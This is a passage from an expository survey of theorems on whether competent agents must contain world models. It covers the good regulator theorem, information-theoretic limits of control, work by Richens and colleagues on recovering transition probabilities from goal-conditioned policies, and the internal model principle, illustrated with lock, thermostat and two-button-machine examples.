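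The theorem applies as it stands when goals require ever longer and more varied sequences of actions. Suppose the layers add combination locks with two buttons. Lock 1 opens with left, right; lock 2 with left, right, left; and each later lock takes one more press in the same alternating pattern. A wrong press permanently jams the lock. The goal for each lock is to start at its first position and open it. "Always left" and "always right" open no locks, so every table's performance must level off. A table with "left" as its default needs a row only for each right press. With 1,000 rows, it can open at most 62 locks, by using its rows on the shortest ones.

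A policy that alternates opens every lock, so it is more robust than any table. The automaton with two states and one loop can implement it if the encoding uses an even number of symbols for the start and goal and then adds one symbol for each press. The policy doesn't predict what a press will do or compare plans.

If coin flips determine the codes instead, no finite automaton satisfies the premise. The chance that a given automaton opens a given lock halves with each extra press the code requires. The sum of these chances over all the locks is finite, so with probability 1 every finite automaton opens only finitely many locks. The theorem remains true but applies to no policy. It is informative only in an environment where no constant action does well but some pattern that a finite automaton can produce does.

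### From two cycles to an agent

Cross presents the result as a starting point and considers the cycles far from anything that would make a policy an agent. They might be part of a definition of agent structure, as features that recognise patterns shared by many inputs. But the theorem excludes only lookup tables, not wall-following, which also uses a pattern of this kind. In a sequence of ever larger loop-free mazes where no fixed passage number leads to the exits, wall-following would be more robust than every constant action.

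We can infer the cycles from robust performance, but an automaton can have them without performing robustly. The alternating automaton has the same loop in a world where every lock opens with two left presses, but it opens no locks there.

The theorem's account of the policy also has a gap, because it describes the structure of the automaton but not of the encoding that turns the history and the goal into the string the automaton reads. Cross requires only that the encoding give different inputs different strings. An encoding could do this and still end every string with the correct next press. One of the post's example automata takes one action for strings ending in 0 and another for strings ending in 1. With this encoding, it would open every lock, including those with coin-flip codes, but all the information about the locks would be in the encoding. Reaching a stronger conclusion would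 require limiting what the encoding can compute.

Cross suggests extending the theorem to more powerful machines, such as deterministic Turing machines, or adding assumptions about the environment that would force a policy to contain something like a world model, a search process or a representation of values. The locks show why the environment matters. Their codes get longer but no harder to predict, so a policy can keep opening them indefinitely by remembering whether it has made an even or odd number of presses.

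## Competence at a single fixed goal

A policy that keeps opening longer locks has to succeed at an endless series of goals, but many machines have only one. A thermostat, for example, keeps one room at one temperature. It isn't obvious that this requires a model of anything, but Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that it does.

In their set-up, a system is in state s with probability p(s). A regulator responds with an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The regulator is described by p(r | s), the probability of each response in each state. It succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are:

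H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

It is 0 bits if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

This standard of success is odd because it ignores whether the outcomes are good. Conant and Ashby's example of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. If every shot passed exactly one metre behind the bird, the outcome would have zero entropy and the hunter would count as a perfect regulator. Conant and Ashby chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

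The proof is short. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. It could lower the entropy by moving a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one, so it wasn't optimal. In each state, then, every action that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, and it can always take just one of those actions without raising the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function from the system's states to actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

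Conant and Ashby concluded that successful regulation requires making a model, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Their theorem is much weaker. It leaves out regulators that choose at random between equally good actions, although these are just as successful. They acknowledge this and call such regulators unnecessarily complex.

The larger problem is that being a function of the state is a very weak requirement. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that a regulator could output whatever state it receives, and this would count as a model of the system however complicated the system was. A constant function counts too. If closing a valve gives the same outcome in every state, a regulator that always closes it is optimal, yet its action carries no information about the system. The proof also gives the regulator direct access to the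 state, so the regulator never has to reconstruct it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They prove that an observer can still always interpret a successful regulator as having one. Like the representation theorems of decision theory, this result is about which descriptions fit the regulator, so it doesn't show that the regulator has a separate modelling component.

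### Storing information before the goal is known

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two stages. In the first, the regulator receives data about the state instead of the state itself, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then acts the same way on any two sets of data that give the same posterior, which is the probability of each state given the data. This is still a claim about behaviour, because the regulator acts as if it had calculated the posterior but may not have done so. The original proof assumed that state and action fix the outcome, but *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops this assumption.

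In the second stage, the regulator receives some data, stores part of it in memory, and only then learns which of several decision problems it faces. Suppose a robot inspects a machine in the morning. Depending on what it hears, the probability that the machine is faulty is 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8. In the afternoon, the robot receives a job.

If the robot's only possible job is to decide on a repair, which is worth doing when the probability of a fault is above 0.5, it needs to store only "repair" or "leave". It can forget the difference between 0.1 and 0.4. A second possible job might be to decide whether to order a spare part, which is worth doing when the probability is above 0.25. The robot doesn't know in the morning which job is coming, so its memory must now distinguish all three cases. Adding a thousand more jobs would not change what it has to remember. But a thousand jobs with thresholds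 between 0.4 and 0.8 could not replace the spare-part job, because none of them requires the robot to tell 0.1 from 0.4.

Wentworth requires that, for any two different posteriors the data could produce, at least one possible problem has different optimal decisions under the two. An optimal regulator's memory must then differ whenever the posterior differs. He also requires the memory to hold as little information as possible, so if a rattle and a smell of burning both put the probability of a fault at 0.8, the memory can't record which of them the robot noticed. Together, the two requirements make the memory equivalent to the posterior, with exactly one memory state for each posterior.

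The regulator has to keep the information because it faces a variety of problems. If it faced only one, it would need to store only its decision. The limit on memory is also necessary, because otherwise the regulator could store a recording of the machine and interpret it later.

This is closer to a conclusion about internal structure, since the memory is a real part of the regulator. However, the theorem assumes from the start that the regulator has a memory through which all earlier information must pass. It shows only what that memory contains, and only up to a relabelling, so the robot could store A, B and C without storing the numbers 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The contents also concern the machine's present state, while how the machine would respond to a repair is already built into the optimal decision rule.

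### How much observing the state can help

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a number on the information that success requires. They compare open-loop controllers, which act without observing the system, with closed-loop controllers, whose actions can depend on its state. The system starts in a random state X, the controller takes an action C, and the system moves to a new state X′. The controller's success is the reduction in entropy, H(X) − H(X′). For a closed-loop controller,

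ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X; C).

The first term on the right is the largest reduction an open-loop controller can achieve. The second is the mutual information between the state and the action, which is the average number of bits by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about the state.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can either leave it or flip it. An open-loop controller acts without sensing the switch, so it can't reduce the entropy: the switch remains equally likely to be in either position. A closed-loop controller can sense the position and flip the switch if it is down, so the switch is always up afterwards. This removes 1 bit of entropy, and the controller's action carries 1 bit of information about the initial state. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, both quantities fall to 0.53 bits.

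An observer can use the inequality in reverse. If a controller removes more entropy than any open-loop controller could, the excess is the minimum amount of information its actions carry about the state. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls for inferences of this form. A guide to the theorem, *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, illustrates the inference with a game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the output is 00000; otherwise it is the computer's string. A player who can't see the computer's string does best by always entering the same string, such as 11111, which lowers the output's entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who can see the computer's string and copies it gets 00000 every time, so the output's entropy is zero.

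The second player can succeed with slightly less than 4.94 bits of information. Suppose the player copies every string except 00000, and enters a random other string when the computer picks 00000. The output is still always 00000, but the player's choices carry only 4.80 bits about the computer's string.

The inequality still holds because its open-loop term is a maximum over all possible initial distributions, not only the actual one. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explain that the maximum is necessary because a controller that has observed something faces a different distribution from the original. In the game, the open-loop maximum is 1 bit, which a blind player achieves by entering 11111 when the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability. Removing all 5 bits therefore requires at least 4 bits of information.

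A player needs information to remove entropy, but can have information without removing any. For example, a player who sees the string and enters the opposite of every digit has 5 bits of information but removes no entropy, because the strings never match.

The theorem covers a single step and, like Conant and Ashby's, treats low entropy as the goal. Others have partly relaxed both restrictions. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to convex cost functions, and *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated control.

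A more important limitation for agent-structure conjectures is that the information concerns only the system's current state. Noise-cancelling headphones need a microphone to detect the noise they cancel, whereas earplugs reduce noise without detecting it. The theorem can therefore help distinguish a controller that senses from one that doesn't, but it can't show that the controller has information about how its actions change the world, which is what a world model contains.

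### A machine with two buttons

Harwood and colleagues measure information about those effects. Their policy observes the current state directly, while a separate observer doesn't know the transition probabilities. They ask how much the observer can narrow down the environment after learning that the policy is optimal for a known reward function.

The smallest interesting case has two states and two actions. Suppose a machine is either running or stopped, and at each step an operator presses a green or a red button. Four probabilities describe the environment. Each button has one probability of keeping a running machine running and another of restarting a stopped machine. The operator's goal is to keep the machine running for as much of the time as possible.

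If a policy keeps the machine running with probability k and restarts it with probability q, the long-run fraction of time it runs is

q / (q + 1 − k).

For probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, this fraction rises with both k and q. The best policy therefore presses the button more likely to keep the machine going when it is running, and the button more likely to restart it when it is stopped.

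Suppose the observer learns that the optimal policy is "green when running, red when stopped". The compatible environments are all those in which green is at least as good as red for a running machine and red is at least as good as green for a stopped one. Three of them are:

| Keeps running, green | Keeps running, red | Restarts, green | Restarts, red | Time running under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
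| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 86% |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% |

The policy is the same in all three, although one machine hardly ever runs and another hardly ever stops. The observer has learned which button is better in each of the two states, but none of the four values. If all values were equally likely beforehand, the average estimate for the better button in each state rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the estimate for the worse one falls to 1/3. Each comparison halves the set of possible environments, so the policy gives the observer 2 bits of information.

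### Why the answer is n log m

The 2 bits match Harwood and colleagues' formula of n log₂ m bits for n states and m actions. There are mⁿ deterministic policies that choose each action based only on the current state. The proof shows that each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore shrinks the set of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information.

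The shares are equal because of a symmetry. Swapping the two buttons' effects while the machine is running also swaps which button is optimal in that state. This swap pairs each environment in which green is optimal for a running machine with one in which red is, and it doesn't change the volume of any set of environments. A similar swap connects any two policies in any environment of this kind.

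The proof must also handle ties, where more than one policy is optimal. In the example, a tie requires two probabilities to be exactly equal, and the environments where this happens have zero volume. In general, the difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, meaning it equals a convergent power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Harwood and colleagues show that the difference is not zero everywhere by constructing an environment in which one of the two policies does better.

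The result holds for every non-constant reward function over states. The policy may maximise total reward over a finite number of steps, discounted reward over an infinite number, or long-run average reward. The one exception is a single-step task in which some states are never the starting state, because the policy's choices in those states make no difference.

The exact figure depends on the observer's prior. Harwood and colleagues prove the same result for any prior that relabelling the actions leaves unchanged, not just the uniform one. For other priors, the information equals the observer's initial uncertainty about which policy is optimal, which is at most n log m bits. If the observer of the machine was already 90% sure which button was better in each state, and the two judgements were independent, learning the policy would provide only 0.94 bits instead of 2.

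The number n log m is also the length of the policy written as a table with one action per state, so the policy couldn't carry more information than that about anything. The theorem shows that, under these priors, the policy's information about the environment reaches this limit, with every entry in the table contributing.

The observer must also know the goal. If the operator were equally likely to want the machine running or stopped, "green when running, red when stopped" could mean that both choices are best for keeping it running or that both are worst. The policy would then carry 1 bit of information instead of 2. The theorem also requires exact optimality. On the second machine in the table, an operator who always presses red keeps it running 3.85% of the time, compared with 3.92% for the best policy. Someone who knew only that the operator was within 2% of optimal couldn't tell which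 button was better for a running machine. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must carry.

Adding more reward functions over states would not reveal the machine's probabilities. With two states, every non-constant reward function of this kind favours either running or stopped. The optimal policy for one that favours stopped makes the opposite choice in each state, so the observer learns the same two comparisons. As in Wentworth's theorem, extra objectives help only if they separate cases that the earlier ones did not. A penalty for pressing the red button would do so, because the operator's choice would then depend on how much better red was, but Harwood and colleagues leave action-dependent rewards to future work. The either-or goals of Richens and colleagues, which concern whether a transition will succeed at least a given number of times, also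 separate such cases.

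## Competence at many goals in one environment

An operator whose only goal is to keep the two-button machine running reveals which button is better in each state, but not how well either button works. On the first machine in the table, for example, green restarts a stopped machine with probability 0.3. The operator's choices can reveal this probability only if the best choice for some goal depends on it. Richens and colleagues constructed such goals for every transition in an environment. They proved that any policy competent at these goals determines all the transition probabilities to within a known error.

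Two older problems also relate a world model, a policy and goals. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a world model and a policy. Richens and colleagues find the world model from a policy and the goals it receives.

### Sequences and alternatives

The goals are sequences and alternatives like those the maintenance robot faced, and an either-or goal has the depth of its longest alternative.

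Richens and colleagues require the agent to move on to the next sub-goal as soon as it has satisfied the current one. For the goal "eventually press green on a stopped machine, then have the machine running at the next step", this means that the first green press on a stopped machine counts, and if the machine stays stopped, the operator has failed. The best achievable probability of success is then 0.3. Without this rule, "eventually" would let the operator keep trying until the machine started. The operator would succeed with certainty, and we would learn nothing about green from the goal.

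The premise is that a deterministic policy has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal of depth n or less. It contains no assumption about the policy's training or architecture, or about whether its preferences are rational.

Under the conditions on the environment described earlier, Theorem 1 holds for any n above 1. From the policy alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P such that

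|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the green button, where P = 0.3, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 101 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.065 |

Competence at depth 11 reveals little about the probability, since the estimate could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.53. More surprisingly, the last row shows that a policy that may fall 90% short of the best achievable success on every goal still reveals the probability to within 0.065, if its goals are long enough.

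### Betting on the number of restarts

Suppose the machine is running, and the operator receives the following either-or goal, which has a threshold k:

- press green now, and then have at most k of the next 50 green presses on a stopped machine restart it; or
- press red now, and then have more than k of those 50 presses restart it.

This is a probe goal. The first press only signals which alternative the operator is pursuing. Both alternatives then require the same 50 presses, whose outcomes the operator can't influence. The number of restarts follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. The first press is therefore a bet on that number, and Nayebi restates the proof in terms of bets.

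Richens and colleagues have to show that the best achievable probabilities are exactly the binomial ones, even in a large environment where getting back to the tested state is difficult. They imagine adding an action that returns the agent to that state from anywhere. Adding an action can't lower the best achievable probability, and with this one the best probability is binomial, so the binomial value is an upper limit. In the original environment, a policy that keeps heading back to the tested state eventually reaches it with probability 1, because the environment is finite and communicating. The policy therefore achieves the upper limit without the extra action.

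With 50 presses, the probability of at most 10 restarts is 0.08, so an optimal operator given the goal with k = 10 presses red. At k = 20 the probability is 0.95, and the operator presses green. The probability passes one half between k = 14, where it is 0.447, and k = 15, where it is 0.569. The operator therefore switches from red to green at k = 15, which is a fraction 0.3 of the 50 presses.

The observer only needs to give the policy the same goal with different thresholds and record the first action each time, without ever watching the machine. A binary search takes six queries to find the threshold at which the first action changes. The observer then repeats the procedure for every other transition.

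### How a failure rate blurs the switch

An imperfect policy may bet on the less likely alternative, as long as that alternative is at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the other. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, whichever alternative the policy chooses must have a probability of at least

(1 − δ) / (2 − δ).

For δ = 0.2 this minimum is 0.444. The policy must press red at every threshold up to 13 and green at every threshold from 15 up. At k = 14, where the alternatives have probabilities of 0.447 and 0.553, it may press either. The observer's estimate is 14/50 or 15/50, so the error is at most 0.02.

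To cover every P, every δ and any number of presses N, Richens and colleagues use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. It states that a random quantity is t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), whatever its distribution. Let k* be the threshold at which the policy switches to green. At k* − 1 the policy still pressed red, betting on k* or more restarts, so that outcome has a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). If k* is t standard deviations above the mean, then

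(1 − δ)/(2 − δ) ≤ 1/(1 + t²), and therefore t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The green press at k* gives the same limit for a switch below the mean. The mean number of restarts is NP and the standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)). Dividing by N gives

|k*/N − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with N presses has depth 2N + 1, because it contains the signal and two sub-goals for each press, one for pressing green on a stopped machine and one for the outcome. Replacing N by (n − 1)/2 gives the formula in the theorem. The three rows of the table correspond to 5, 50 and 500 presses.

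The same reasoning explains the row with δ = 0.9. With 500 presses, the mean is 150 restarts. The probability of at most 130 restarts is about 3%, less than a tenth of the probability of more than 130, so even this policy must press red at k = 130. It can press either button only when k is between about 136 and 163, which keeps the estimate between 0.27 and 0.33. A failure rate of 0.9 still constrains the policy this much because the limit applies to every goal, so the policy may never make a choice whose probability of success is less than a tenth of the best choice's.

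If δ is zero, the policy always bets on the more likely alternative and switches exactly at the median number of restarts. The median of a binomial distribution is within 1 of its mean, so k*/N is within 1/N of P. With 500 presses, the error is at most 0.002, while the general formula only bounds it at 0.02. An imperfect policy can bet either way over a range of thresholds that covers a fixed share of the distribution. The distribution's width grows as √N, so the error shrinks only as 1/√N. For small δ and large n, the paper gives an error of order δ/√n + 1/n.

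The formula allows no error if P is 0 or 1, and these cases are indeed exact. If green never restarts the machine, a policy with any failure rate below 1 can't bet on any restarts. But with 50 presses, an optimal policy makes the same bets for every P below 0.0137 as for P = 0, because zero restarts is then more likely than one or more. The error is small in absolute terms, but the observer can't tell a rare event from an impossible one. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited goals doesn't have to learn about transitions that hardly ever happen.

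They also note that for any δ below 1, the error can be made as small as one likes by increasing n. This is true if the failure rate stays the same as goals get longer, but for an actual policy it usually doesn't. For example, a policy that is 95% as likely as the best one to complete a task is only 0.6% as likely to complete it 100 times in a row. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a general result of this kind for deterministic policies that base each action only on the goal and the current state. If such a policy isn't optimal, then for every failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows. An imperfect policy of this type therefore meets the premise only up to some depth, which limits the accuracy the theorem can guarantee.

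### Goals that end after one step

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues show that this lack of a guarantee is not a weakness of the proof. They do so with a second theorem about myopic goals, which the agent must achieve at the next step.

For a myopic goal, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest chance of leading to one of the acceptable states. Suppose the machine is stopped, and the operator presses red when the goal is "running at the next step" and green when the goal is "stopped at the next step". These choices would also be optimal on a machine where both buttons have the same effect, whatever their shared probability of causing a restart. The observer therefore can't rule out any probability that green restarts the machine, and the same construction works for any transition in any environment. So even a policy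 that is optimal for every myopic goal places no limit on any single transition probability (Theorem 2).

The policy still carries some information, because the operator's choices show that red is at least as likely as green to restart the machine. But Theorem 2 is about guaranteed limits on individual probabilities, and a comparison between two unknown probabilities can't provide them.

With a myopic goal, the policy only compares one action with another, because the action that shows its choice is also the action whose effect matters. Probe goals avoid this problem by separating the signal from the trials, so the first press commits the operator to a prediction about green alone. Even when the goal has a single trial, and therefore depth 3, an optimal policy's first press shows whether P is above or below one half in its environment.

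Theorem 2 also depends on the observer seeing only the policy's choices. Many trained agents calculate a Q-value for each action, which is an estimate of the future reward that follows from it. If the reward is 1 for a machine that is running at the next step and 0 otherwise, an accurate Q-value for green on a stopped machine is 0.3. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which an observer can recover an environment's dynamics from the Q-values of a goal-conditioned agent.

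### Probe goals with two alternatives

Richens and colleagues remark that their proof requires the agent to be competent at only n of the goals of depth n. This count is for a single transition, with one goal for each threshold. An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |S|²|A| transitions, so Nayebi says the whole model requires on the order of n|S|²|A| goals.

These goals are few, but each is very large. "At most 14 restarts in 50 presses" is a choice among all the orders in which 14 or fewer restarts could occur, not a sequence of sub-goals. Written out in full, each probe goal with 50 presses lists all 2⁵⁰ possible orders of success and failure, about 10¹⁵ sequences.

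Cifuentes calls the number of alternatives in a goal its width, and proves that goals of width 2 are enough. In the machine's case, the operator receives goals like this one:

- press green now, and then have r green presses in a row restart a stopped machine; or
- press red now, and then have 50 green presses in a row fail to restart it.

The r restarts have probability 0.3^r and the 50 failures have probability 0.7⁵⁰. An optimal operator bets on the restarts when r is 14 or less and on the failures when r is 15 or more. The observer doesn't know the restart probability P, but can infer from these bets that P¹⁴ ≥ (1 − P)⁵⁰ ≥ P¹⁵, which puts P between about 0.292 and 0.302.

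Cifuentes's result is consistent with the earlier remark because the two papers give counts of different things. In both proofs, the number of goals per transition grows in proportion to the number of trials, but Cifuentes reduces the size of each goal from exponential in the number of trials to linear. If the premise requires competence at a whole class of goals, that class is also smaller, because the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, while the number with width 2 grows only singly exponentially. Richens and colleagues had already used two-alternative goals in a simplified algorithm, which they describe as less accurate than their main one. Cifuentes proved that the error is at most of order log n / n.

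In the statement of Theorem 1, n is the goal depth, but in the proof and the algorithms it is the number of trials, and the goal depth is 2n + 1. Cifuentes's theorem also uses n for a number of trials. An optimal policy needs competence at goals of depth 2n + 1. A policy with a failure rate below one half needs depth 6n + 1, because one of the alternatives can require up to 3n successes in a row.

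For imperfect policies, the new error shrinks faster than the original 1/√n. With the original goals, raising the threshold by one near the median of a binomial distribution barely changes the odds, so a tolerance of 20% can cover many thresholds when N is large. Under the new goals, each extra restart in a run multiplies the run's probability by 0.3, so the same tolerance can shift the point where the policy switches by at most one step. The logarithm in the new error comes from rare transitions. If P is below about 0.056, an optimal policy chooses 50 failures in a row even when the alternative is a single restart, and the observer estimates P as zero. With the original goals and the same number of presses, this happens only when P is below 0.0137.

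The simpler goals are also nearly impossible to achieve. The chance of 50 failures in a row is about one in 56 million, and the chance of 14 restarts in a row is about one in 21 million. In the original probe goals, the better alternative always has a probability of at least one half. An evaluator could confirm the premise for the original goals by counting successes over a modest number of runs, but would need hundreds of millions of runs for the simpler ones. Competence at the simpler goals means picking the better of two very unlikely alternatives, and it is hard to see why ordinary training would produce it unless the policy already calculates probabilities.

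Lu and colleagues use a different bet, between exactly r restarts and exactly r + 1. An optimal policy switches its choice when r + 1 passes (N + 1)P, so the error is of order 1/N. With N = 50, P = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, their limit on the error is 0.012, compared with 0.065 from the formula of Richens and colleagues. But the limit contains a term proportional to δ that doesn't shrink as N grows. Neighbouring numbers of restarts have almost equal probabilities near the peak of the distribution, so a policy with δ = 0.2 can choose either bet over a range of r that grows in proportion to N. At that failure rate, their limit for P = 0.3 never falls below 0.07, however long the goals are. Their guarantee also covers only transitions that pass a check based on the true transition probability, so an auditor can use it to confirm that a policy's bets match a known probability, but not to discover an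 unknown one.

### Near-optimal by its own model

In all these proofs, the policy's success is measured in the real environment. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that has a model M and comes within a factor (1 − δ) of the best achievable success according to M. The premise and proof are the same as before, except that every probability is calculated from M. The observer therefore recovers the probabilities in M, which may be wrong.

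Suppose the operator believes that green restarts the machine with probability 0.6, when the true probability is 0.3. The operator then switches at k = 30 instead of 15, and the observer recovers 0.6. The operator is consistent but not competent. At k = 20, for example, the operator bets on more than 20 restarts, which has a true probability of 0.05, when the other bet would have succeeded 95% of the time.

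The bets alone don't show which premise holds, because an operator who wrongly believes the probability is 0.6 makes the same choices as an optimal operator of a machine where it really is 0.6. Telling them apart requires checking the bets against the machine. In a related result, Lu and colleagues prove that if a policy does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a model in which it does well on all of them, and that this model differs from the true environment by at least a calculable amount. A model that makes sense of a policy's behaviour is therefore evidence about the world only if the policy also succeeds in the world.

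This variant resembles the representation theorems of decision theory, but it assumes less about the agent's preferences. Savage's theorem requires a complete ranking of the available actions that satisfies strict axioms, while this variant needs only the action the agent actually takes and tolerates some inconsistency. But it assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that agents have models. It is useful for finding out what an agent believes.

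### Recoverable but perhaps unused

Richens and colleagues state that Theorem 1 proves the policy encodes a world model, not that the policy uses it to plan. The probe goals require almost no planning, and the only skill is in choosing the first action. Cifuentes points out that after that action, an agent can move entirely at random and still have the best achievable chance of success. The goals have no deadline, so a random walk eventually makes all the visits they require. He adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

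A policy could therefore place every bet correctly by storing one number for each transition and comparing it with k. For the two-button machine, it would need four numbers. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, these are a world model, and it is quite accurate. But the policy only compares each number with k. It doesn't combine them to predict a series of events or choose between plans, and it may fail at every goal that isn't a probe goal.

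This matters for two of Richens and colleagues' conclusions. They suggest that learning a set of simple tasks can give an agent enough knowledge to generalise, in principle, to any task. The theorem supports the claim about knowledge, but an agent that stored only the four numbers would still need a planner to turn them into new behaviour. In *General agents need world models*, the conference version of the paper, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) also ask whether model-free learning, which trains a policy without building an explicit model, could be a shortcut to general agents. The theorem gives good reason to think that an agent trained this way must still learn how the environment behaves, since the finished policy contains that information. It doesn't establish whether the policy needs a separate component for that information.

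Exceeding the failure-rate limit is not evidence that an agent lacks a model, because an agent with an excellent model might still plan badly and exceed the limit. The procedure could then return poor estimates.

Even perfect transition probabilities leave some questions about the environment unanswered. Suppose green has just failed to restart the machine, and we want to know whether red would have worked at that moment. Red succeeds with probability 0.6 overall. If red works in every situation where green does, the probability that it would have worked is 0.43. If the two buttons never work in the same situation, the probability is 0.86. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so the same policies are optimal. Nayebi proves more generally that transition probabilities predict what an action will do, but usually can't determine what a different action would have done in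 its place.

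## Competence at one goal when the environment changes

The two-button machine stays the same while the operator's goals vary. A heating controller instead has one goal, keeping a room at 20 degrees, while the weather varies and the heater wears out. The internal model principle is a result in control theory about such controllers, and its conclusion covers their internal states as well as their behaviour.

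### A controller that generates its own cycle

Suppose the room settles at the outside temperature plus one degree for each unit of heating power, and it is 10 degrees outside. A fixed setting of 10 units reaches the target of 20 degrees, but if the heater weakens and each unit adds only 0.9 degrees, the room settles at 19. Simple feedback helps only partly. A controller that supplies 9 units for each degree below the target settles at 19 even with a new heater. At 99 units per degree the shortfall is 0.1, but no controller of this type can remove it, because it supplies no heat when the shortfall is zero.

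An integral controller stores a power setting, which it raises while the room is colder than 20 degrees and lowers while the room is warmer. The setting stops changing only when the room is at exactly 20 degrees, however weak the heater has become.

Even this isn't enough if the outside temperature rises and falls every day. The heating must then keep rising and falling too, while the room stays at 20 degrees and the controller receives no error signal. The controller therefore has to generate the cycle itself, using an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period.

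Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, proved the general result for linear systems. They assumed that the controller keeps the system stable and brings the error to zero, even after small changes in certain parameters. They proved that such a controller must use feedback of the quantity it regulates, and that the feedback path must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance and the target. The integral controller's stored setting is such a copy for a constant disturbance, since both follow the rule "stay the same".

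Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a version of the principle that uses only sets and functions. For example, the outside world might cycle through night, morning and afternoon, each of which needs a different amount of heat. Wonham assumes that the whole system eventually settles into a pattern driven by this cycle, and that the error is then always zero. He also assumes error feedback, which means that as long as the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. Finally, he assumes detectability, which means that someone who watched only the controller could eventually work out the outside world's starting state.

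If the controller were in the same state at night as in the morning, it would go through the same sequence of states afterwards both times, because nothing outside influences it. Someone watching the controller could then never tell night from morning, which contradicts detectability. So the controller has a different state for each of the three outside states, and its states follow one another in the same order as those of the outside world. Detectability is less restrictive than it looks because, as *The Internal Model Principle*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship, explains, one can count two outside states as one if the difference between them never affects the controller.

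The theorem doesn't need to assume error feedback if regulation still works under a rich enough set of changes. In Wonham's second result, parameter changes can pair a given controller state with any state of the outside world and any state of the heating system, and the controller's next state is the same in every case. The next state therefore depends only on the controller's present state, which is what error feedback means.

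This conclusion is closer to what Wentworth wants than the information theorems are, because it describes states inside the controller. It is still weak, because a three-position timer with feedback-adjusted power settings would satisfy it without planning anything. Wonham says the principle captures only a primitive kind of intelligence.

The controller's model also leaves out the heater. It reproduces the daily cycle, which keeps its form, but not the heater's strength, even though that strength changes. The controller doesn't need this information because feedback corrects its errors. An agent that has to act once can't rely on feedback to correct its mistakes.

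### One decision under many interventions

Richens and Everitt study agents of this second kind, such as the driver who chooses between a dirt track and a main road. They describe the task with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its nodes are chance variables (rain and mud), one decision (the route) and one utility (the negative of the journey time). Each chance variable has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. If the driver sees a weather forecast before choosing, an arrow runs from the forecast to the decision.

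The environment changes through local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. An intervention can fix the variable, add a constant to it or, for a yes-or-no variable, reverse it. Richens and Everitt exclude interventions such as "make rain depend on mud", which would create a circular dependence if mud already depends on rain. An observer who used one would be assuming part of what they are trying to learn. The changes may also hide some of the agent's observations.

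The premise covers mixtures of local interventions as well. In a mixture, one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, and the driver knows q but not which of the two will happen. Under every such shift, the driver's expected utility must be within δ of the best achievable:

E[U] ≥ E*[U] − δ

Here δ is a fixed amount, such as one minute, and not a proportion as in the theorem about goals.

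Theorem 1 covers optimal agents (δ = 0). For almost all environments that meet the conditions described earlier, an observer who knows the utility function can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility from the agent's policies under all these shifts. "Upstream" includes variables that affect the utility only through the agent's decision. For instance, the forecast has no effect on the state of the track, but a driver who relies on it needs to know how well it predicts rain.

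Theorem 2 extends this to agents with some regret: the observer can recover an approximate model from them. Theorem 3 proves the converse, that anyone with the true causal model can find the optimal policy for any utility that depends on these variables, under any shift. Small errors in the model cause proportionately small regret.

### Where the best choice flips

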